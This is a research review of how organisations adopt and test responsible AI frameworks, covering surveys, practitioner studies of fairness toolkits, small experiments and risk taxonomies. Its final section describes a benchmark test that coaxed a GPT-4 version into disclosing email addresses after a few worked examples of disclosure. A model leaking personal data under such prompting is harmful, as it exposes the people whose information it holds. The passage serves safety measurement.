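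Another answer shows how loose the idea of influence is. The share of respondents naming a US presidential executive order on AI as an influence rose from 19% to 21%, although the government had revoked the Biden administration's order in early 2025. Respondents may have had a later order in mind, or may have kept practices they adopted under the old one, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between the two.

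The share of organisations that said the OECD's AI principles influenced them fell from 21% to 16%. The principles may also reach companies through laws and standards that borrow from them, so these figures could understate their effect.

BCG asked who primarily holds an organisation accountable for its use of AI. In response, 87% of respondents named internal bodies or people, and 7.5% named external regulators. So a law can influence most companies even if very few feel mainly accountable to a regulator.

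### What the trend supports

Both survey series that covered policies or programmes show a large increase. In BCG's surveys, the share of organisations implementing responsible AI rose by 33 percentage points in about three years, and in McKinsey's, the share without a policy fell by more than half in one year. The surveys show the same trend despite using different samples and questions, so many more large organisations probably have an official policy than in 2022. Having a policy is the third of six steps from awareness to changed outcomes, just before use by a team.

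The evidence for deeper change is mixed. McKinsey's average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3, even though McKinsey added a section on AI agents (systems that take actions with some autonomy) in which most organisations scored poorly. The World Economic Forum highlights that the share of companies at stage 3 rose from 14% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, but the share at stage 1 also rose, from 8% to 14%. Treated as numbers, the stages averaged 2.06 in 2024 and 2.05 in 2025, so companies made no overall progress.

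The two surveys also disagree about regions. In the Forum's data, 32% of Latin American companies are at stage 3 or above, compared with 14% in North America. McKinsey gives both regions an average of 2.2. Some of this disagreement may be chance, because the Forum's Latin American sample has only 104 companies, but it is still a reason to be cautious about a year-on-year change of a few tenths of a point.

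In BCG's figures, mature programmes appear to have grown roughly in step with programmes in general. In 2022, 16% of organisations had a mature framework and 52% had a programme, a ratio of 31%. In 2025 the figures were 25% and 85%, a ratio of 29%. BCG concludes that many companies are "chasing the label, not the substance". Some probably are, but nearly a third of the programmes were less than a year old and another 40% were between one and three years old, so other companies may not have got to the harder parts yet.

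The survey question closest to actual practice was which risks organisations were actively mitigating. The share mitigating inaccurate output rose from 55% to 71% in a year, while the share mitigating unfairness fell from 29% to 22%. The share who considered fairness a relevant risk also fell, from 34% to 30%, but by less. The same survey found far fewer companies without a policy, but the spread of policies has not so far led more companies to say they are working on fairness. A company's own customers are likely to notice inaccurate output, whereas unfairness often harms people who never learn that an AI system was involved.

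## What happens when a framework reaches a development team?

In studies published since about 2023, practitioners often describe using responsible AI toolkits, checklists and company policies in their ordinary work, whereas many in earlier studies had never tried one. But practitioners in the recent interviews still complain of too little time, too little training, and guidance too general for their product. Almost no researchers have tracked a framework's use through to a launch decision, so the evidence that teams use frameworks is much stronger than the evidence that they act on the results.

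### Who the researchers asked

Deng and colleagues give the fullest account in their review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched four computer science databases by keyword, checked the first 300 results for each query in broader databases such as PubMed, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers with original evidence from industry practitioners, which excluded papers that propose a tool without asking anyone who might use it.

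Most of the evidence is what people reported in interviews, surveys and workshops. The interview studies averaged 27 participants, the surveys 201, and the workshops 12. Workshops were used in 26 papers, and some papers combined these methods.

Most of the participants are also Western. According to the review, 130 of the 161 papers included people from the United States, 62 included people from the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, and only nine included people from Asia. Elsewhere the review gives much lower participation figures, 38.42% for the US and 14.21% for the UK. These probably describe where the authors work, because they equal 73/190 and 27/190, and 73 papers had American authors and 27 had British authors. The gap in coverage matters because practice may differ between regions. In several studies of Asian practitioners, many technically trained people played down responsible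 AI and were enthusiastic about technological progress, but nine papers are too few to show how common that attitude is.

All nine reviewers know the field well, having already published studies that met the review's criteria. But five of them work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft created Fairlearn and a fairness checklist that appears in the review, so those five are partly judging how well their employer's tools have done.

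### What changed after about 2022

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives the best account of the earlier period. It draws on interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies, followed by a survey of 267 practitioners. Teams often learned about serious fairness problems from customers or the press. "You'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online," said a software engineer who worked on image classification. By contrast, teams looked for security risks before anyone complained. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none.

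The interviewees also wanted a different kind of help than researchers were offering. Most published methods adjusted a model and treated its training data as fixed, while most interviewees said their teams looked to the data first. An engineer working on automated essay scoring said the model needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the company's data. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect essays from, without having to pay someone to score them all. A fairness metric could have shown that the model scored these students badly, but not where to find the missing essays.

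Studies from about 2023 onward report more adoption. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which teams have their own fairness-testing procedures, audit products with toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360, and adapt public guidance, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, to their own work. Some companies have replaced voluntary guidelines with mandatory checklists and internal audits, and some count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024), a study of why developers adopt fairness toolkits, found that fairness testing had become habitual for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn the tools.

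In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. At the time, fairness work usually depended on a few committed individuals. The practitioners hoped a checklist would make it normal procedure, provided it fitted their existing workflow and the company's culture supported it. The resulting *AI Fairness Checklist* is detailed enough to warn teams that considering each demographic group separately can hide harm to people who belong to several. For example, a speech recogniser might work well for women on average and for older people on average, yet badly for older women.

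Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, found data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items and building them into the tools they already used. Deng and colleagues call this a notable shift from the earlier findings. The shift may be smaller than it appears, because the study's stated aim was to understand how practitioners "might contextualize" a checklist, and some participants may have adapted it because they were asked to. The study shows that a team can fit a checklist to its work, but not that many do so unprompted.

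The strongest evidence of change comes from Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed 26 AI practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023. Most comparisons over time use different groups of people, so a difference between the groups can look like progress. Interviewing the same people twice avoids this problem. Deng and colleagues summarise the results as showing that practitioners with varying experience of responsible AI all perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But this finding is about attitudes, and their review also cites Vaast's study as one of three in which practitioners feared that their responsible AI processes were turning into box-ticking.

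### One toolkit, from download to launch

For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched practitioners try to use two toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360. Eleven practitioners completed the study, all of whom had met fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each received data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools and had to build a model to predict who needed extra tutoring. They then spent an hour with the researchers, thinking aloud as they explored both toolkits and tried to apply one.

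Getting started was the easy part. The toolkits are free, and eight of the eleven noticed that Fairlearn works much like scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library. At the time, about 1,200 people had starred Fairlearn on GitHub, a code-sharing website, but a star is a kind of bookmark and only weak evidence that someone went on to use the software.

Before opening either toolkit, most participants had already made mistakes in choosing which attributes to protect. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of the nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes, and none of the seven considered whether other columns might reveal the same information. Neither toolkit helped much at this stage, because both focus on measuring and correcting an existing model.

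The next difficulty was defining the problem. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a student's future grade. Five of them changed the task after finding that the toolkits gave better support for sorting people into categories. That can change who gets help. If the pass mark is 10, a model that predicts grades can distinguish a student heading for 9 from one heading for 2, and a school with few tutors could help the second student first. A model that only predicts pass or fail puts both students in the same group. Only two participants objected to defining the problem to suit the toolkit.

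To run the analysis, most participants pasted code from the toolkit's tutorials, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute would imply. This is riskier than copying code usually is, because the tutorial's author chose which groups to compare and what counts as fair for a different problem.

Practitioners have to **explain the result** to other people. Several participants liked a Fairlearn dashboard that charted disparities, and some thought it would help them persuade managers. Fairlearn's developers had stopped working on the dashboard by the time the study came out. In companies, people often do this explaining themselves. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners did "bridging" work outside their job descriptions, such as translating fairness concepts for colleagues in other roles.

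**The launch decision** was outside the study's scope because the participants had no product to launch. In a survey the researchers ran alongside it, only five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it had none, and 11 weren't sure. And 22 of 24 said demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness at all. This suggests that a developer could do the whole analysis correctly and still have no established process for presenting it and nobody who had asked for it.

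All eleven participants would count as toolkit users in a survey, but most had made a serious mistake before they measured anything, and the researchers did not see anyone's results used in a decision. The hour-long session probably encouraged some shortcuts, but participants said they would take the same ones at work, and 14 of 24 survey respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution.

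More experience with toolkits doesn't necessarily lead to better use. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) describes practitioners who ran every available metric and then chose results to defend their model. AIF360 alone has more than 71 metrics, so anyone who picks one after seeing the results has a good chance of finding a flattering number. The developer of the bank model described earlier could accurately report its perfect score for equal opportunity and omit the others.

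### The obstacles that remain

Deng and colleagues found three complaints in most of the literature, and these persist in recent work. Of the 161 papers, 54 appeared before 2023 and 107 in 2023 or later. Even if all 54 earlier papers reported a given complaint, many of the later ones must have reported it too.

| Obstacle | Papers reporting it | Smallest possible number from 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|
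| Low priority and too few resources | More than 120 | 67 of 107 (63%) |
| Missing knowledge and training | More than 120 | 67 of 107 (63%) |
| Guidance too general for the task | More than 100 | 47 of 107 (44%) |

These numbers measure how often researchers found an obstacle, not how serious it was or how many practitioners faced it. A paper in which two interviewees mention a tight deadline could count the same as one about a company that closed its ethics team.

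#### Low priority

Practitioners in many of the studies describe responsible AI teams as badly understaffed. These teams often work to budgets and timetables set by the people building the product, and meet resistance from leaders when their work would cost money or delay a launch. These problems are worse at start-ups, many of which are struggling to survive and have no dedicated responsible AI staff.

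Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked practitioners at major companies which organisational structures helped or hindered responsible AI work, and what they would want in an ideal future. Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, draw on that study to argue that companies often dilute their principles until little conflict with the business remains. Their example is Meta, which lists "Transparency & Control" among its principles. Full control would let people avoid content that keeps them scrolling, so they would spend less time looking at adverts. Meta provided a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?", which improves transparency much more than control. Sadek and colleagues infer the commercial explanation from Meta's business model and offer no evidence from inside the company.

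Money was also the most frequent complaint in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Viganò, Hauser and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews in Switzerland with nine people in responsible AI roles and two academic advisers. Many companies had no budget for the work, and responsibility was usually spread across legal, IT and other departments. One interviewee said a business manager who badly wanted a project to go ahead might look for "ways to circumvent such checks". Some interviewees worked for ethics consultancies or a compliance provider, which earn more when companies spend more on responsible AI, but people with nothing to sell make the same complaint in many other studies.

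#### Missing knowledge

Some of the missing knowledge is mathematical. In interview studies from 2021 to 2025, people who wanted to use fairness toolkits often didn't understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity, the two metrics that give conflicting results for the bank's model. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand, and so found reasons to accept suspicious model behaviour. Other researchers found the same pattern between 2023 and 2025.

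Other gaps have nothing to do with mathematics. A developer of image-captioning software told Holstein and colleagues that customers had complained because the system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major celebrities from others. The team couldn't tell which pictures to add because nobody on it knew what, say, a particular Taiwanese celebrity looked like, and a course on fairness metrics wouldn't have taught them that.

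Knowledge also gets lost between roles. Engineers struggle to explain an audit to managers and compliance staff, who struggle to turn a policy into something engineers can build. Deng and colleagues report that generative AI has made these problems worse, because a system that can write almost anything has no obvious set of "fair" outputs to test for.

#### Guidance too general for the task

An AI developer quoted by Sadek and colleagues described many published principles as being in the "stratosphere" and wondered how to put them into practice. One of the Swiss interviewees mentioned the proliferation of principles and manifestos, then asked, "But what does it mean in your daily work?"

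Company policies can have the same problem. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), by Stanford researchers and staff of the luxury goods company LVMH, examines how AI governance worked across a corporation with more than 50 business units. A charter with principles such as fairness, privacy and explainability formally applied to every unit, but each had to work out for itself how to comply, whether its software recommended products, forecast sales or chose audiences for advertising. In 2024 the corporation was still developing a central way to check compliance. A company in that position could truthfully report in any of the big surveys that it had a responsible AI policy.

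Even quite technical guidance can assume that a team has data it lacks. Most methods for auditing fairness require each person's sex, ethnicity or other characteristics, which many companies don't collect and some aren't allowed to. Holstein and colleagues report that one team working on automated hiring had only names and internet addresses for some of its data. The team built a program to guess people's sex and ethnicity from these, but found it buggy and decided not to use it, which left them without reliable data for the fairness metrics.

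Deng and colleagues found that 19 papers, about 12% of their collection, proposed a tool designed for a particular application, field or stage of development. One of these tools is Farsight, which Wang and colleagues designed with ten AI practitioners to help people identify possible harms while building a prototype on a language model. Most of the other papers call for more specific guidance without providing any.

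#### Would more money be enough?

The three obstacles overlap. Learning what a metric means and adapting a checklist both take time, so a team with a generous schedule would have less trouble with all three. That makes low priority the most important obstacle. It also suggests that better toolkit documentation will achieve little in a company where nobody has time to read it.

But resources alone wouldn't be enough. The hiring team put in the effort and still lacked usable data, and the captioning team needed people who knew what Taiwanese celebrities looked like. Extra time might not have helped the seven participants who thought removing sensitive data made a model fair, because they didn't know there was a problem to investigate.

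### How far to trust the improvement

Part of the apparent rise in use in the before-and-after comparison must come from changes in whom researchers chose to interview, a weakness the review doesn't discuss. One study it cites for practitioners' unfamiliarity with toolkits, by Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, deliberately recruited people who had never used one. Some of the later evidence, such as a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues, describes established fairness-testing procedures among practitioners who specialise in fairness and would be expected to have them.

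The studies also rely on volunteers, who may not be typical. Holstein and colleagues looked for interviewees partly through news stories about biased products and asked contacts to pass on the invitation, but people often declined for fear of bad publicity or of revealing trade secrets. They warn that those who did take part may have been unusually motivated. The studies therefore probably overstate adoption, since less motivated colleagues may well not use the toolkits that participants say they use. Obstacles such as lack of time and training are probably at least as common as the studies suggest, because those colleagues are unlikely to be doing better.

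The review also doesn't estimate what share of developers use any given framework. Its statement that adoption has "steadily increased" is based on a growing number of studies containing examples of use, but the total number of studies was also growing fast. Vaast's interviews and the rise in official policies in company surveys also suggest that adoption has grown, so some increase is likely, though its size is unknown.

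The evidence is also older than its publication dates suggest. Vaast's second round of interviews took place in 2023 but was published in 2025, and the review includes nothing published after August 2025. Most of the studies concern predictive systems, such as models that score loan applicants, and few look specifically at generative AI. Deng and colleagues write that researchers still need to study how this work is done at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. These companies build some of the most widely used AI systems, but the interview literature contains very little about how their teams use responsible AI frameworks.

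For practical reasons, the older findings may not carry over. A single company could in principle audit a loan model from start to finish, because it had the training data, the model and the applicants' records. A company that builds a hiring assistant on someone else's language model can see how the assistant treats its own applicants but knows little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer may never see the applicants.

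## How many frameworks have been tested, and what did the tests find?

Just over a third of responsible AI tools come with any evidence that their creators tested them. Published evaluations mostly measure whether people can use a tool, and rarely whether it changes what they build. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among 161 studies of practitioners, and a wider search finds a few more. The results of these experiments are mixed. A code of ethics did not detectably change developers' answers to ethical dilemmas, reminders about bias made predictions more accurate but not much less biased, and one purpose-built tool helped people name more potential harms. None of the experiments studied a tool's use through a real product launch.

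### A third of tools, by a generous standard

Kuehnert and colleagues searched for papers on AI governance, judged 416 of the 1,313 results relevant and ended up with 226 tools. For 82 of these (36.3%), the tool's own documentation mentioned some form of validation. The standard for validation was low. Two hypothetical cases were enough for model cards, which are short documents describing a model, and a test of the code was enough for some other tools, so the 82 include tools that nobody had tried in real work.

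The count also leaves out tests that other people ran later. For example, the study in which eleven practitioners struggled with Fairlearn and AIF360 would not make either toolkit "validated". Kuehnert and colleagues chose this rule partly because they doubt that a busy organisation would look for outside studies. They also point out that experts built some of the unvalidated tools in consultation with the people concerned, so a tool without a published test may still be a good one.

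The 82 validated tools mostly serve technical staff, with 78% addressing the work of developers and 54% the work of designers (some address both). Only 18% address organisational leaders, 11% end-users, and 10% (about eight tools) the communities an AI system affects. Coverage of project stages is also uneven. Of the validated tools, 60% cover statistical modelling, 27% cover monitoring after launch, and 23% cover deployment. The fewest, 17%, cover the first stage, when an organisation decides whether the system is worth building.

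These are shares of the validated tools, so a low figure could mean that creators rarely test tools for a group or that they rarely make any. For affected communities, the second is at least part of the explanation, because tools for them were also scarce among all 226. Only one validated tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, gives affected communities a say in whether a system should exist. Many of the others help people only after a system has launched. One is a browser extension that shows who may be targeting its users with political adverts.

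The gap at deployment matters because a model that passes a fairness test can still lead to unfair decisions. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study of a child abuse hotline in which workers made different decisions from the same algorithmic output. A toolkit that examines only the model would not detect those differences.

### Why most evaluations measured usability

Berman and colleagues looked more closely at a smaller set of 27 tools, discussed in 37 publications. They started with 243 candidates and removed 98, including mathematical methods, sets of principles, seven tools that were unavailable or sold only under commercial licences, 35 entries that were organisations, information websites or purely conceptual proposals, and four entries unrelated to responsible AI. From the remaining 145, they chose the 27 to cover a range of types, creators and stages of development. They also tried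 to include widely adopted tools, but found no evidence of use for seven of the 27.

The most common ways to evaluate a tool were workshops, follow-up surveys and worked examples. In three publications, the tool's developers reported their own experience of using it. These methods can find serious problems. In one evaluation, almost half of the participants using only the tool could not correctly interpret what a model did. But most of these methods can't show what would have happened without the tool.

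Four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, but only two investigated it. One studied a workshop guide in a classroom, and the other studied a guide across a series of pilot workshops. A third asserted that its guide's effectiveness would give it a "societal impact", and the fourth pointed out that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed. Berman and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so four in 37 is not an estimate for the whole field, but the tools they left out are unlikely to have a much better record.

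Many evaluators chose usability largely because it was what the designers were aiming for. The designers assumed that their users were busy, so they tried to build tools that people could learn quickly and use with "little or no code", and then tested whether they had succeeded. Usability is also much easier to study than effectiveness. A researcher can give one participant a public dataset, such as US census records from 1994, and watch for an hour, whereas effectiveness depends on what that participant's manager and colleagues do next.

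Berman and colleagues point out that a tool fitted so closely to existing habits may not change them. If a team normally leaves ethical questions until the day before launch, a checklist that takes five minutes on that day will fit the team's routine without changing it. A checklist that requires a meeting before anyone collects data might prevent more harm, but an evaluator who measures only fit would recommend the five-minute one.

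But a tool can be both easy to use and effective. In one of the experiments described below, people learned more from the easier tool.

### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, describes its code of ethics as "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. The code covers software in general, but many AI frameworks also list values and rely on developers to apply them.

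The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told slightly over half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them access to the full text. Everyone then responded to the same 11 dilemmas, such as whether to download company data to a personal hard drive so they could keep working at home.

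The researchers found no statistically significant difference between participants who saw the code of ethics and those who did not on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 (43%) chose to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who did not see it.

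This experiment is good evidence against a large effect from reading the code once, but it can't rule out a moderate one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI ethics guidelines, goes too far in citing it as showing that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero" and that they do not change professionals' behaviour. The comparison group also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the text of the code adds to a general appeal. It measured what people said they would do, in a single sitting. With about 50 professionals in each group, a real rise from 20% to 40% on a given dilemma would have had only about a 60% chance of reaching significance, before correcting for the number of dilemmas. McNamara and colleagues also note that several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found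 no effect.

Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories. None of them chose to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. This more encouraging side result is only weak evidence that a memorable example works better than a list of values, because the study didn't assign students to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may differ in other ways.

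### Reminders, guidance and better data

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) measured algorithms as well as the people who wrote them. About 400 engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of information on a job application. Most were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Each algorithm made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

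The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

- training data with realistic flaws in how people came to be included
- training data without those flaws
- the flawed data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for the flaws

The trial's registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, describes the flaw as selection bias against women, meaning the women in the data were not representative of women in general.

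The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. Suppose five engineers predict scores of 230, 240, 250, 260 and 270 for a woman who would really score 260. Their average is 250, which is 10 points too low (bias), and the predictions are widely scattered (variance). If a reminder makes the engineers more careful, their predictions might all fall between 245 and 255. These would be more accurate, but an employer using them would still underrate her by about 10 points on average.

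Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most engineers didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms turned out worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. The researchers could not randomly assign understanding, so the successful engineers may have been more skilled. Still, the result suggests that the more specific guidance practitioners ask for in many interview studies can backfire when people don't have the time or knowledge to apply it.

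Better data had the clearest benefit. Cowgill and colleagues attribute most of the bias to the training data. About a third of the benefit of good data arose because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to incentives. These results support looking to the data first, as most of the product teams interviewed by Holstein and colleagues did.

The workshop paper gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so readers can't tell whether a reminder would be worth a company's effort. The setting was also easier than most workplaces. The engineers had a grade or a fee at stake, no product manager was pressing them to meet a launch date, and the right answer was defined by a test score that everyone could check.

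### Naming more harms

Farsight, the tool for spotting harms while building a prototype, has also been tested in a randomised experiment, run by its creators. *Farsight* (2024) compared the tool with a simplified version, Farsight Lite, and with existing guidance that combined Microsoft's instructions for anticipating harms with a published list of 20 harm categories. The experiment therefore also tested two frameworks that were already available.

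The researchers recruited 42 people through mailing lists and personal contacts at Google. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing potential harms from an AI system that summarises emails. Then each used one of the three aids, randomly assigned, to think about a system that detects toxic text. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser without any help, so the researchers could see whether they had got better at spotting harms by themselves.

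| Aid (14 people each) | Average change in number of harms named unaided |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Existing guidance | −0.14 |

People who had used either version of Farsight named significantly more harms afterwards, while those who had read the existing guidance did not. This difference suggests that practice alone doesn't explain the Farsight users' gains. Participants also rated both versions of Farsight as easier to use than the guidance.

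Some participants who used the existing guidance said they had started to think more about under-represented groups, and several called its harm categories a "mental checklist". The researchers suspect that reading the guidance tired some people out. With only 14 people in that group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

Seven raters scored the importance of the harms by likelihood and severity, and none of the aids significantly changed either average. Agreement among the raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four of the raters were among the paper's authors, but none of the seven knew which aid had produced which harm.

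The experiment ended before participants had to fix anything, though some suggested remedies, such as letting people appeal when the system removed their posts. One said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth building, and another noted that developers have few incentives to look for harms. Farsight also displays news reports of past AI incidents, an approach close to the one the Volkswagen result supports. Participants rated that panel lower than the other features, partly because the incidents often had little to do with their own prompts.

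Researchers have also tested documentation in at least one controlled experiment. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes a laboratory test of DocML, which prompts data scientists to document their models. The researchers observed how participants used and updated the documents.

All four experiments tested efficacy, so they don't show whether a team under pressure would act on a longer list of harms.

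### How large would a real trial need to be?

A hypothetical large company wants to know whether a harm checklist changes its products. Its teams now find and fix a harm before release in 20% of launches. The company thinks the checklist would be worth the effort if it raised this to 40%.

The company should count fixes as a share of all launches. If it counted only launches where a team found a harm, a checklist that turned up many trivial problems would change which launches it compared. It should also assign whole teams to use the checklist or go without, because engineers on the same team would share it.

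The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of launches needed in each group, if every launch were independent:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.4 and p̄ is their average, 0.3. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The answer is about 82 launches per group.

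But launches by one team are not independent, because they share a manager, a schedule and a set of habits. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-team correlation, which is 0 if launches by the same team are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. With five launches per team and a correlation of 0.1, the company has to multiply its sample by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.4. Each group then needs 115 launches from 23 teams, for a total of 230 launches from 46 teams.

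| Improvement to detect | Independent launches per group | Launches per group, five per team | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 60% | 23 | 33 | 7 |
| 20% to 40% | 82 | 115 | 23 |
| 20% to 30% | 294 | 412 | 83 |

Following the same teams for longer would have limited benefit. With ten launches per team instead of five, the company would still need 16 teams per group to detect the rise to 40%, and the trial would take twice as long.

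Few studies of responsible AI come near this size. Holstein and colleagues needed ten large companies to reach 25 product teams, and the average interview study in Deng and colleagues' review had 27 participants. A trial with only 14 independent launches per group, matching the number of people per group in the Farsight experiment, could reliably detect an increase from 20% to about 70% but would probably miss a much smaller one. Cowgill and colleagues got a large sample by studying individuals doing a homework assignment, which takes far fewer resources than studying teams building a product.

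Small studies can still show that a toolkit confuses its users, but a company could conclude very little from a small study that found no improvement in launches.

### Are trials the right test?

One objection is that trials are a poor fit for software that keeps changing. A trial normally assumes that the thing being tested stays the same, but developers constantly update their tools and AI teams keep changing how they work. By the end of the 230th launch, the checklist may be on its third version and the teams may be building a different kind of product.

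Berman and colleagues answer with examples from education, where researchers run trials despite policy changes, teacher strikes, school closures and pupils who move from one group's classroom to the other's. Medical researchers also test changes in procedure across hospitals that differ greatly. Both fields have had trouble reproducing published results. But changing conditions are a good reason to have a comparison group. If a new language model arrives halfway through the trial, it will affect teams with and without the checklist, whereas in a before-and-after study, researchers could easily attribute the model's effects to the checklist.

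Researchers in these fields can also estimate effects when they can't assign groups at random. Suppose one division of the company adopts the checklist in January and another does not. Over the year, the share of launches in which a harm was fixed rises from 20% to 35% in the first division and from 20% to 30% in the second. The first division improved by 15 percentage points, but the second improved by 10 without the checklist, so the estimated effect is 5 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two divisions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Other people can examine that assumption, which may be wrong.

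A second objection is that people disagree about how to judge the outcome. The bank model described earlier has a large disparity by one fairness metric and none by another, so a trial could find that a tool succeeded or failed depending on the metric the researchers chose. Farsight's raters all had experience in responsible AI, but they hardly agreed on which harms were severe.

Education has a similar dispute about test scores, which may measure how well pupils take tests instead of what they have learned. Critics also warn that rewarding a single measure discourages new ideas. Berman and colleagues conclude that evaluators should look for both the effects a tool's designers predicted and those they did not, and that the people an AI system affects should help decide what counts as an improvement.

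They also recommend writing down a "theory of change", a chain of claims about how a tool is supposed to work, and testing each link. For a form that documents datasets, the first link is that the dataset's creators record its important limitations. The second is that engineers read the form before they choose the dataset. The last is that fewer engineers use data that is unsuitable for their task. Researchers can check whether engineers read the form even if people disagree about what "unsuitable" means or how to define fairness. If no one read it, there is little point in testing the later links. Disagreement about fairness is a bigger problem when testing the final outcome, because a trial can show what changed but not whether the change was fair.

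The hardest objection to answer is that outside researchers need a company's permission to assign its teams to groups or read its launch records. Berman and colleagues, who included Google researchers, say that getting access to practitioners is a well-known difficulty. In some of the evaluations they read, the evaluators recruited only from their own employer, a large technology company.

Education and medicine offer less help here. The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse reviews evaluations of teaching methods against common standards, and the World Bank has funds for testing development projects. Governments can ask for evidence from many schools and development programmes because they pay for them, but this gives them no leverage over a private company's internal checklist. Berman and colleagues suggest giving a role to government agencies, research centres and groups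 such as the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, but these bodies would still need companies to cooperate or a law requiring them to.

A large company has the teams and records to run the trial itself, and some may have done so. Berman and colleagues looked only at public documents, because a team choosing a tool can't learn from results that other companies keep private.

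## Why do lists of AI risks rarely turn into measurements?

Naming a risk takes a line of text, but measuring it requires someone to decide how the harm would come about, how a tester could provoke it, what to count, and how much is too much. There are at least 74 AI risk taxonomies, and most leave those decisions to the reader. Researchers have still built plenty of safety and fairness tests, but many of these measure something other than the risk in their name, and AI developers publish results for only a handful.

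### From a named risk to a grade

Eticas, a company that sells audits of AI systems, has published a worked example of how to get from a listed risk to a measurement. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) go through every step from one entry in the company's list, the leakage of personal information, to a grade for a real model. They ran no new tests and used figures from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark whose creators had tried to get a March 2023 version of GPT-4 to disclose email addresses.

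| Step | Decision | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | What could go wrong? | Personal information leaks |
| Mechanism | How would it happen? | The model reveals information from a conversation to another party |
| Test procedure | How can a tester provoke it? | Ask for an email address after showing the model zero, one or three examples of such a disclosure |
| Metric | What should the tester count? | The share of trials in which the address appears in the output: 0%, 51% and 84% |
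| Severity threshold | How bad is each figure, from 0 to 5? | 1, 4 and 5 |
| Grade | What is the overall verdict, from A to E? | E, because the highest severity is 5 |

The three rates average 45%, which hides the fact that the model resisted a plain request every time but gave way in about half the trials after a single example. Eticas therefore grades the worst result and adds a label, which here is "systemic" because two of the three results had a severity of 3 or more. But this makes the grade depend on how hard the auditor tries to make the model fail. An auditor who stopped after the first procedure would have recorded a severity of 1, which Eticas describes as no or trivial concern.

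The thresholds also reflect a judgement about what makes a leak serious. The top severity score, 5, starts at a disclosure rate of 60% for information that a user typed into the conversation. It starts at 30% for information the model memorised from its training data, because the person concerned may not know that the model holds it. A rate of 51% is therefore a 4 for typed information but would be a 5 for memorised information.

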